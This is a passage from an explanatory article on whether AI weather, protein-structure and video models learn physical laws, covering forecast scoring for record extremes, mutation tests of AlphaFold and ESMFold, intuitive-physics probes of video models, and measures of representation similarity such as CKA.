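Suppose a town's record high is 41°C. Tomorrow's temperature depends on clouds that nobody can predict yet, and is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. A forecaster who knows the dynamics perfectly knows these five temperatures and their probabilities, but she must give a single number. To minimise her expected squared error, she forecasts the average, 40°C.

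On days that break the record, the temperature is 42 or 44°C, so her forecast is too low by 3 degrees on average. On days that beat the record by at least 3 degrees, it is too low by 4. Her error grows with the margin, although her forecasts have no ceiling and she has no gap in her knowledge. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove in general that, for fixed information, raising the threshold for selecting outcomes can never reduce the average underestimate.

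The table compares her forecast with two others. One is a perfect physical simulation of a single possible future, which is equally likely to produce any of the five temperatures. The other always predicts 44°C.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Records forecast correctly | Mean squared error, record days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 40°C | 8 | 0% | 10 |
| One simulated future | 16 | 40% | 18 |
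| Always 44°C | 24 | 100% | 2 |

The worst forecast overall is the best on record days, because scoring only those days ignores false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found a similar pattern in real forecasts. Zhang, who led the original study, is a co-author. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on records set over land in 2022. These are some of the results, averaged over forecasts of one to ten days:

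| Record | Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES generally had the lowest squared error for heat, cold and wind when only record days were counted, as in the original study. It did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times on a score that covers all days but counts only the part of the error beyond the record. That score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues also separated how informative the forecasts were from how well their values matched the outcomes on average. The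 models' forecasts were about equally informative about records, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so.

The statistical reply therefore explains why AI models forecast too few records and why their underestimates grow with the margin, but not why HRES had smaller errors on record days. In the example, one simulated future is also too low by 3 degrees on average on those days, and its squared error is 18, compared with 10 for a forecast of the average. The simulation has the larger squared error however one selects the days by outcome, as long as both forecasters have the same information, because it adds its own random variation.

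HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. For heat, this could partly be because HRES forecasts records too often. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states) in more than 80% of record-heat cases. They attribute this to a single simulation not shrinking towards the average. But an ordinary ensemble member doesn't shrink either, and it would be above the average only about half the time, so HRES must either tend to forecast higher temperatures than the other members or contain information that they lack.

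### Which dataset counts as the truth

Biegert and colleagues checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. They acknowledge that this choice also arguably favours HRES slightly. ERA5, the main alternative, arguably favours AI models trained on it.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared errors in two-day forecasts for 2020 using the same forecasts and record events but different reference datasets. For heat records, GraphCast's typical error was 1.42°C against ERA5, and HRES's was 2.27°C. Against the operational analysis, GraphCast's error was 1.40°C and HRES's was only 0.87°C. The ranking reversed in the same way for cold records. Without independent measurements, the temperature comparison is weak evidence of which model represents the physics better.

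Wind is a more persistent problem for the AI models. On observed wind records, HRES had the smallest errors whichever dataset defined the records or measured the errors. This is the strongest remaining part of the original finding, but it too can be explained without missing physics. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi predict the west–east and south–north parts of the wind separately. If the wind will blow at 20 metres per second from either the west or the south, averaging each part gives a wind of only about 14 metres per second. Uncertainty about direction can therefore make a forecast too weak even when the speed is certain.

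*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted single-number forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES into probabilities by the same statistical method to make them more comparable. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed for thresholds that corresponded to records. The method fits the conversion to the same data it uses for scoring, so it measures how useful the forecasts could be, not how accurate they were when issued.

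### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models avoid much of this difficulty by producing an ensemble. In the example, a perfect ensemble would give a 40% probability of a record. The Brier score measures such a forecast by

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The perfect ensemble scores 0.24 on average. The forecaster who always says 40°C has in effect given a probability of zero and scores 0.40, while one simulated future scores 0.48. This score includes false alarms, and no forecast can beat the true probabilities on average.

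Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022. For record heat forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the observed records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

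A simple statistical correction, fitted to earlier forecasts, reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%. Many of its missed records therefore came from correctable errors in its average or spread. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%, which did not close the gap.

These results used ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference for scoring forecasts. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 still beat the physics-based ensemble for records, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast beat it by 7% and 16%. This comparison is the most convincing part of their case, although the operational analysis and ERA5 also draw on station data.

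Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles further beyond the record. They measured each margin in units of the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. Their score, a version of the continuous ranked probability score, covers both the probability of a record and its size:

∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, x is the actual temperature, and 1(x ≤ z) is 1 when x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. Only temperatures above the threshold u count. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18–34% at the record and by 55–62% at two units beyond it.

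Most of the gain at the larger margin came from cases in which no such heat occurred, so it is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it looks. The physics-based ensemble gave these extremes more than eight times the probability justified by their frequency in ERA5. Only 28 combinations of place and time were that hot, and many of them probably came from the same heatwaves. On those cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a measure of the whole forecast.

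The evidence for cold is better. At two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's average score on the 203 cold cases that occurred was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for the physics-based ensemble. Results for wind varied by model. ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the physics-based ensemble at every margin and lead time, WeatherNext 2 did worse than the ensemble for the largest margins at longer lead times, and a small version of GenCast did worse throughout.

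The two studies disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast heat records too rarely, with about 1.5 observed for each one it predicted, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted extreme heat far too often. The studies used different datasets, grids and margins, so both findings could be correct. An AI model's lead over the ensemble partly reflects the ensemble's errors, so a growing lead does not necessarily mean that the AI model extrapolates well.

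### What a broken record can test

Almost all the evidence in this dispute concerns local records. A good forecast of record heat in London could draw on similar hot days in Madrid, as GraphCast probably drew on other storms for Dubai. This is an achievement, because the network must recognise which features of the weather matter and apply them in a new place, but it could still be interpolating among the world's past weather. The AI ensembles' success shows that local records are not a general limit on what networks can forecast, but it does not show that the networks have learned laws that hold beyond all their training data.

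Failures to forecast local records are also hard to interpret. A forecast that gives a single number can fail because it averages over possible outcomes, and changing the dataset can reverse the ranking of the models. The withheld-cyclone experiment avoids both problems by comparing networks that differ only in their training data. Its result does resemble a ceiling, but for storms stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data.

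None of these studies repeats that experiment with a probabilistic model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three such models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than globally. They also reproduced the wind-pressure relationship in ECMWF's analysis, after a correction for differences in the overall range of values. However, their training data included strong cyclones. One could train a probabilistic model only on weak cyclones and check whether it gives a realistic probability to a Category 5 storm.

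Success in that test would be much better evidence of a learned law than any number of forecasts of local heat records. Failure would show less, because many rules can agree on weak storms and differ on strong ones, and the training data may not single out the right one. According to the compression argument, a constrained network will learn the physical law because it is the shortest of these rules. In the only controlled test so far, FourCastNet learned a rule that was just as accurate for ordinary weather but failed for the strongest storms.

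## Protein and video models tested with altered or impossible inputs

Researchers can also test protein and video models on inputs unlike their training data, such as a protein sequence that evolution would never have kept or a video of an event that cannot happen.

### How related sequences reveal contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types. Biologists call the amino acids in a chain residues. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, so residues far apart along the chain can touch.

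Suppose a protein's positively charged residue 30 touches its negatively charged residue 85, and their attraction helps hold the fold together. A mutation that makes residue 30 negative weakens the protein, unless a second mutation makes residue 85 positive. Natural selection tends to preserve pairs with opposite charges, so a biologist who lines up versions of the protein from thousands of species will find that positions 30 and 85 often change together. She can infer that they touch without knowing anything about electric charge.

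The lined-up collection is called a multiple sequence alignment. *Sequence-based calculation of local energetic frustration in proteins* describes this kind of inference, often called direct coupling analysis, and notes that some prediction tools rely on it without training on any protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 receives an alignment and the sequence whose structure it must predict. It could therefore predict structures accurately by learning to read alignments, even if it learned little about the forces that fold a protein.

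### AlphaFold's energy function

Proteins generally fold into a shape with low free energy. A program that could calculate this energy for any shape could in principle find the right one by search, but there are far too many possible shapes to check them all. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) proposes that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function and needs the alignment mainly to find the right region to search. The paper uses "energy" more loosely than thermodynamic free energy, to mean a score that is best near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a shape.

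To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold a sequence together with a decoy, a candidate structure that might be good or bad. They hid the decoy's own residue types and most of its side-chain atoms, so that these would not reveal which sequence it belonged to. They then scored each decoy by

(AlphaFold's local confidence) × (its overall confidence) × (similarity of its output to the decoy).

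The last factor is necessary because AlphaFold's confidence refers to its own output, which can differ from the decoy.

On 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, the rank correlation between this score and the decoys' true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures, and 0.760 for Rosetta's hand-designed energy function. Roney and Ovchinnikov also tested AlphaFold on proteins from CASP14, a structure-prediction contest, where it outperformed every method entered for judging candidate structures.

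AlphaFold could not simply have recalled the structures of the 133 proteins, because its predictions from sequence alone had an average TM-score of 0.408. The TM-score measures how similar two structures are, with a maximum of 1, and researchers usually treat 0.5 as the threshold for the same fold. AlphaFold could thus identify a good structure that it could not find from the sequence alone. When Roney and Ovchinnikov used one copy of AlphaFold to propose structures and another to score them, the search improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins.

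The score also depends sensibly on the sequence. When researchers searched for sequences that AlphaFold would match to a known protein shape, on average 29.1% of the residues were the same as in the natural protein. Methods based on Rosetta's energy function do about as well.

This is good evidence that AlphaFold learned more than how to read alignments. It is weaker evidence that AlphaFold learned the physics of folding, because a function that recognises which local shapes usually go with which residues could also rank decoys well. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* found that AlphaFold's scores correlated with measured binding strengths for one protein, LC8. Its researchers still think the learned energy function is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima. Natural proteins sit near those minima, but a badly mutated protein may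 not.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer models predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. On a standard benchmark with the binding site given, AlphaFold 3 placed more than 93% of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true position, compared with about 60% for the physics-based program AutoDock Vina. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, cite these figures and test whether the models respond correctly when the reasons for binding are removed.

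Their main example is CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They identified 11 residues that touch ATP and changed all of them in three ways:

- to glycine, the smallest residue, which removes the side chains that held ATP;
- to phenylalanine, a bulky residue that fills the pocket;
- to residues with very different size and polarity.

They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

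| Binding site of CDK2 | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Where four co-folding models placed ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.61 | In the site |
| All glycine | 0.42 | In the site, in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | Entirely in the site for two models; shifted but still biased towards it for the others |
| Dissimilar residues | 0.00 | In the site |

Masters and colleagues count the glycine result as a failure, but their own simulation suggests otherwise. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, and it remains bound about two-thirds as often as before. The other two alterations are much better evidence of failure, because in several of those predictions atoms of the protein and ATP overlapped, which is physically impossible.

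All four models had CDK2 with ATP in their training data. MEK1 with an inhibitor was not in that data, yet three of the models kept the inhibitor in nearly the same position after each alteration. Models can therefore fail to respond to these changes even when they were not trained on the exact complex.

Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes with each of the three alterations. Each time, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Among predictions with confidence above 80 out of 100, the ligand was near its natural position in 78% of cases without mutations and in 42–52% with them. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to the mutations, but probably too weakly. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the published simulations do not cover these 285 complexes, and some of the glycine versions may still bind their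 ligands.

Changing the ligand produced more varied results. Glucose binds to its protein through hydrogen bonds, and each added methyl group removes one hydrogen-bond donor. In the simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and zero with three. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the site after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues called the expected response, though it came earlier than in their simulations. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually. The researchers also replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. In the simulations, the altered molecule did not bind even at a charge of +1, but the four models hardly moved it at that charge. At +3, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out.

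These errors are partly understandable. Experimental structures that include a ligand usually show it bound, so the models have few examples of a ligand that does not stay bound. The models also have to place the ligand somewhere, and the original pocket may be the least bad guess. Neither point explains the overlapping atoms, or why confidence was such a poor guide to which positions remained valid.

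The researchers' explanation is that mutating a few residues hardly changes the rest of the input. A database search with the altered sequence will probably return the same related proteins, so the model receives the same alignment and any known structures it uses as templates are also unchanged. The altered sequence is then the only part of the input that shows the binding site is gone.

### Folds that survive heavy mutation

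Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, applied the same idea to whole proteins. They mutated between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, favouring the middle of the chain. They chose disruptive substitutions, such as replacing a small water-repelling residue with a large polar one. They then compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for each mutant and the original protein.

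Single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold on average when 40% of their residues were changed, and most also kept it when 10% were deleted. AlphaFold 3's mean confidence score was 0.62 when 20% of the residues were changed, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction. The predicted folds of proteins with close relatives in the training data were no more resistant to mutation than those of proteins without them.

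Feldman and colleagues did not make any of the mutants in a laboratory, so the correct structures are unknown. A protein can keep its fold while evolution changes more than 40% of its residues, but natural selection acts at every step, whereas these substitutions were meant to be harmful, so it is very unlikely that most of the mutants would fold normally. The researchers also mutated 15 proteins that can switch between two folds, targeting regions known to control the switch, and the predictions still changed little. This result is limited evidence because they mostly chose the new residues by their general scheme, and nobody knows which fold, if any, those mutants would adopt.

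Feldman and colleagues also argue that AlphaFold 3's confidence reflects the availability of similar training structures more than the quality of the prediction, but their figures do not support this ranking. For single-chain proteins without close relatives in the training data, confidence correlated at 0.51 with the similarity of the best-matching earlier structure and at 0.59 with the accuracy of the prediction. The two explanations are also hard to separate because familiar folds are probably easier to predict.

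These results may be compatible with the evidence for a learned energy function, because the tests used different inputs. Roney and Ovchinnikov removed the alignment, so AlphaFold 2 had to evaluate how well a sequence fit a shape. In the mutation tests, AlphaFold 3 received alignments, and an alignment of natural relatives indicates the natural fold however badly the query sequence has been damaged. A network could have learned a reasonable energy function and still make little use of it when the alignment clearly indicates a fold. Feldman and colleagues list this as one of several possible causes, along with training structures that consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins.

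One could test this by giving AlphaFold a mutated sequence with its natural structure as the decoy and no alignment. If the confidence score fell as the mutations became more harmful, the network would contain the relevant information but not use it when given an alignment. If the score stayed high, the learned energy function would be much cruder than the decoy rankings suggest.

### What a protein language model stores

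ESM-2 does not use an alignment of related sequences. It was trained to fill in hidden residues in natural protein sequences, much as some language models learn to fill in missing words. A second network, ESMFold, turns ESM-2's latent states into three-dimensional structures. Because the combined system predicts structures from a single sequence, some researchers wondered whether it had learned how proteins fold.

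Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, compared three explanations of what ESM-2 might have learned: the physics of folding, a separate set of statistics for each protein family, or statistics for pairs of short fragments that many families share. ESM-2's accuracy depends strongly on how many similar sequences were in its training data, which already counts against the physics explanation.

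Zhang and colleagues first looked at isoforms, variants that arise when a cell leaves out part of a protein. One variant of human myoglobin lacks two of the helices that normally cover its water-repelling interior. ESMFold predicted that the rest of the protein would keep its usual shape to within 0.81 ångströms, leaving a water-repelling cleft exposed. AlphaFold 2 predicted the same structure, with an even smaller deviation of 0.49 ångströms from the usual shape. Such a protein would probably unfold or clump together, although the researchers had no experimental structures to confirm this.

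They then measured what ESM-2 had learned about pairs of residues. They changed each residue in a sequence to each of the 20 types and recorded how much this altered ESM-2's predictions at every other position. Pairs with strong effects on each other should be in contact in the folded protein. For pairs far apart in the sequence, the top predictions were right 80% of the time on average, compared with 67% for a standard linear method that uses an alignment. ESM-2 had therefore stored in its weights statistics like those that other methods extract from an alignment.

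To find out how ESM-2 retrieves contacts between residues, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein's sequence except two segments of 11 residues that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed more residues. For segments near each other, revealing about 16 neighbouring residues on each side was enough to recover half of the contacts, and was about three times as effective as revealing residues at random. Recovery was often sudden. In one protein, ESM-2 missed the contact between two helices with 13 neighbours visible on each side but predicted it fully with 14.

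This pattern fits a model that retrieves stored fragments much better than one that calculates forces, because a force calculation would rarely depend so sharply on one extra residue. ESM-2 does not need the whole fold to predict a contact, though Zhang and colleagues accept that it might also store some complete folds, since a long enough visible stretch of sequence could identify the whole protein.

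The fragment explanation also fits Feldman and colleagues' comparison of ESMFold and AlphaFold 3. When they mutated 20–40% of the residues, ESMFold's predictions changed far more than AlphaFold 3's. For one protein with 40% mutated, AlphaFold 3's prediction kept a TM-score of 0.753 with the original, while ESMFold's fell to 0.293. The mutations would make stored fragments unrecognisable, so a system that retrieves fragments should fail at about this point whether or not the real protein would unfold. ESMFold's greater sensitivity therefore may not reflect better physics.

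### Compression without folding physics

Zhang and colleagues include a calculation that bears directly on the compression argument. A typical protein of 256 residues has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of residue types. Storing a statistic for every combination in 20,000 protein families would take

20,000 × 32,640 × 400 ≈ 261 billion numbers.

But most pairs of residues never touch. If each residue has about four contacts, and each contact involves two residues, there are only 512 contacting pairs per protein, and the total falls to about 4 billion. Sharing fragments between families would reduce it further. ESM-2's improvement starts to level off at about 3 billion parameters.

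The match is only approximate, but it suggests a kind of compression that finds real structure. Storing only the pairs of amino acids that touch takes less capacity, and those pairs reflect the protein's shape. However, the model still learns a large set of statistics rather than a law of folding.

A description of the forces between atoms would take far less space than 4 billion numbers. Training does not find it, probably in part because it would take too long to use. Predicting a fold from forces requires searching an enormous number of shapes, while ESM-2 has to produce its answer in a fixed number of steps. The compression argument compares the lengths of descriptions but ignores how long they take to use. When time is limited, a larger set of statistics can be the best option available. The task also matters, because the residues in a natural sequence depend on its evolutionary history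 and function as well as on how it folds.

### Video generators and the nearest case

Video models learn from much messier data, so the most informative tests use simple simulated scenes. Kang and colleagues trained video generators of increasing size and tested them on familiar conditions, new combinations of them, and conditions outside the training range. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey of world models, reports that larger models became nearly perfect on familiar conditions but failed on the other two. It calls their generalisation "case-based" rather than rule-based.

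Suppose a model is trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones, then tested on a fast red ball. A model that has learned a rule for motion keeps the ball moving fast, whatever its colour. A model that relies on similar training examples might match the ball to the red ones and slow it down. Both would predict the training combinations perfectly, so making the second model larger would not necessarily help.

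Commercial-scale generators show the same problem under less controlled conditions. *World Models* concludes that they capture regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling downwards, without enforcing the laws behind them. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, tested gravity, momentum and Newton's first law separately and then in sequences where the end of one process starts the next, such as a ball rolling off a ledge, falling and hitting another ball. Scores were generally lower for the sequences, and *Apple-π* concludes that the models are poor at carrying positions and velocities from one process to the next.

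Lower scores on sequences don't establish this on their own. A model that handles each of two processes correctly 70% of the time, independently, will get both right only 49% of the time, even if it passes the state between them perfectly. A better comparison would start the second process from the same state in a separate video. The benchmark also found that the models did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. This result is easier to interpret because the physical laws are the same in both and only the appearance differs.

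### Predicting latent states instead of pixels

Meta's V-JEPA hides parts of a video and predicts their latent states, which another copy of its encoder computes. Since the encoder also learns, it can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. VideoMAE also hides parts of a video but has to reconstruct their pixels.

Garrido and colleagues compared such models in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The researcher shows the model matching possible and impossible events, such as a ball passing behind a screen and a ball vanishing behind it, and checks which it predicts less accurately. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues,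 2026) summarises the finding as evidence that some understanding of physics emerges from ordinary video, particularly in models that predict latent states.

V-JEPA can discard unpredictable detail and does better at recognising impossible events, which fits the compression argument, but its comparison with VideoMAE does not isolate compression. Both models can use encoders of the same size and latent states of the same width, so neither has to pass its information through a narrower layer. They differ in their prediction targets. The method of measurement may also favour V-JEPA. A pixel predictor's error comes largely from texture and small shifts in position, which can hide its response to a vanished ball. Similarly, average pixel error was a poor guide to the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' pendulum videos.

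Punzo and colleagues avoided that last problem by training probes on the models' latent states. They used two sets of videos. In IntPhys2, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a model passes only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, a one in six chance at random. In MVP, a model must judge both videos in a closely matched pair correctly, which independent guesses would achieve one time in four. The table gives the percentages passed with a linear probe and with an attentive probe, which can compare different moments and places in the video.

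| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latent states | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent states | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | Pixels | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Pixels | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video (a generator) | A cleaner version of a noisy video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

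On MVP, the models that predict latent states score slightly higher than the pixel predictors. On IntPhys2, VideoMAE, a pixel predictor, scores highest, although some scores varied by more than ten percentage points between training runs of the probe. Pixel predictors therefore also contain the information needed to recognise impossible events.

The large gaps between the two probes' scores make even the best results hard to interpret. V-JEPA's score on MVP doubles when the probe can relate different moments to each other, so much of the ability to recognise an impossible event may come from the probe. The models also differed in training data and procedures, so Punzo and colleagues do not attribute the differences in scores to the prediction target alone. Isolating the effect of compression would require training one design on the same videos and varying only how much information its latent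 states can hold.

### Where motion appears inside video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 at every layer. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible events jumped from near chance (50%) to 85–95%. In videos of a single moving ball, probes could recover its speed from the earliest layers but its direction only from about the depth of that jump. All of this information was most accessible in the middle of the network and less so towards the output.

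*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found a less distinct transition. Its probe for physical plausibility was already 69.8% accurate at the first layer tested and peaked at only 70.1%, five layers later. The paper describes this as broadly consistent with Joseph and colleagues' finding, but near-peak accuracy at the first layer suggests that the probe relied at least partly on simple visual cues.

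Joseph and colleagues also asked whether the model reuses its representation of direction of motion to judge whether an event is possible, as a physics simulator would, and found that it apparently does not. The directions in the latent state that encode motion overlap with those that encode possibility about as little as random directions would. This is consistent with the network having separate solutions for separate tasks, and it resembles the result for the orbit-predicting network that forecast well but failed the inductive bias probe.

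Joseph and colleagues then suppressed the parts of the network that compare nearby patches of the video at this depth. One version reduced accuracy in judging possible events from 78.3% to 51.9%, close to chance, but left direction fairly readable (R² fell from 0.97 to 0.83). Another almost removed direction (R² of 0.14) but left accuracy at 61.7%. Recognition of objects in still images hardly changed in either case. The researchers conclude that both abilities depend on the same local processing. The results support some shared dependence, but the two versions affected the abilities to different degrees, so the abilities probably also rely on different parts of that processing.

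The ball's decoded direction was difficult to change. Altering the latent state along one probe's direction left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target, but altering it along all the latent directions that carried this information brought the error below half a degree. Successive probes could find about 40 to 50 of these latent directions before the information ran out.

Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against compact state variables. It does show that V-JEPA 2 has no single number for the ball's direction that a researcher could adjust. But one angle is enough to locate a point on a ring, even if the ring curves through 40 dimensions. The 40 dimensions therefore describe how the network lays out the variable, and don't mean that it needs 40 variables. Spreading one variable across so many dimensions is still the opposite of what a narrow layer would produce.

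The experiment is also weaker evidence of use than it appears, because it measured the outcome with a probe on the altered state. Changing a latent state along the directions that a probe reads will change the probe's reading. A test of use would check whether V-JEPA 2 then predicts that the ball will arrive somewhere else. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) cites work reporting such effects in other models, where changes along probe directions altered the predictions of learned simulators.

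### Cues that usually agree with the physics

Protein and video models both do very well on inputs like their training data, where a superficial cue and the physical cause nearly always lead to the same answer. Nearly all natural relatives of the protein CDK2 have a site that binds ATP, because evolution removes most of those that do not. A protein fragment seen in training usually appears in the same fold elsewhere. A ball that looks like one in the training videos usually moves like it too. We therefore cannot tell from accuracy on such data whether a model relies on the cue or the cause, and more data of the same kind would not help. Local weather records have a similar limitation, because a model can often forecast them from similar weather elsewhere.

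When researchers alter an input so that a cue no longer matches the physical cause, the network's error indicates which cue it used. If ATP stays in a blocked pocket, this suggests that the network relied on the alignment or the overall sequence. If a contact reappears when one more residue is visible, this suggests a stored fragment. The inference is firmest when researchers change one cue at a time and know the correct answer independently, as Masters and colleagues did from simulations of CDK2. A next experiment could keep CDK2's blocked binding site but replace the alignment with sequences that carry the same mutations. If AlphaFold 3 then moved ATP out of the pocket, the alignment would have caused the original error. If ATP stayed, the error would more likely come from information stored in the network's weights.

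## What agreement between separately trained models shows

Researchers can compare separately trained networks without knowing the right answer, whereas tests with altered inputs are most informative when the answer is known. If two networks of different design arrive at similar latent states, the similarity is hard to attribute to either design, so what they share may reflect the world. Agreement would also support the compression argument's premise that training finds the shortest description.

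### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known version of this argument is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things, because the paper treats images and text as similar shadows of reality.

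Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to get close to the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. Their point about simplicity resembles the compression argument, but their point about size conflicts with it because it predicts more agreement as the limit on parameters loosens.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision and language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, it measured how many of the picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or one or two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is real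 but far from complete.

They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world, where every picture or caption corresponds to exactly one event and loses no information about it. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Its ideal latent states f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The right side is the same whether a and b are pictures or captions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

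The models in this proof share a table of how often things occur together. Clear skies occur with frost as often as frost occurs with clear skies, so the table cannot show which causes the other. Even complete convergence of this kind would not give a network the physical law. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to examine what representations do in tasks.

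### Centred kernel alignment

Two networks can store the same information in different numbers, so researchers usually compare similarities between inputs instead of the latent states themselves. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this in three steps. For each network, subtract the average latent state. Then, for every pair of inputs i and j, multiply the matching numbers in their latent states and add up the products. This gives a table K for one network and L for the other, and

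CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Suppose network A represents three inputs by −1, 0 and 1, and network B represents them by −1, −1 and 2. The rows of K are (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and those of L are (1, 1, −2), (1, 1, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). The products of matching entries in K and L sum to 9. The squared entries sum to 4 for K and 36 for L, so CKA is 9/√(4 × 36) = 0.75.

CKA ignores shifts, rotations and changes of overall scale, so a pendulum network that stores the angle θ and angular velocity ω scores exactly 1 against one that stores θ + ω and θ − ω. A perfect score therefore does not show that either network uses the textbook variables. If the second network instead stores θ and ω + θ³, the score is generally lower, even though this nonlinear recoding keeps all the information.

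The directions of greatest variation also dominate CKA. For example, two weather networks might each store two uncorrelated numbers. The first represents the season and is the same in both networks. The second represents storms and has a third of the first's variance. Even if the storm numbers are unrelated between the networks, CKA over many inputs is 3²/(3² + 1²) = 0.9.

### Agreement by chance

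*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, can be high even for unrelated latent states. The score expected by chance grows roughly with the number of latent variables divided by the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

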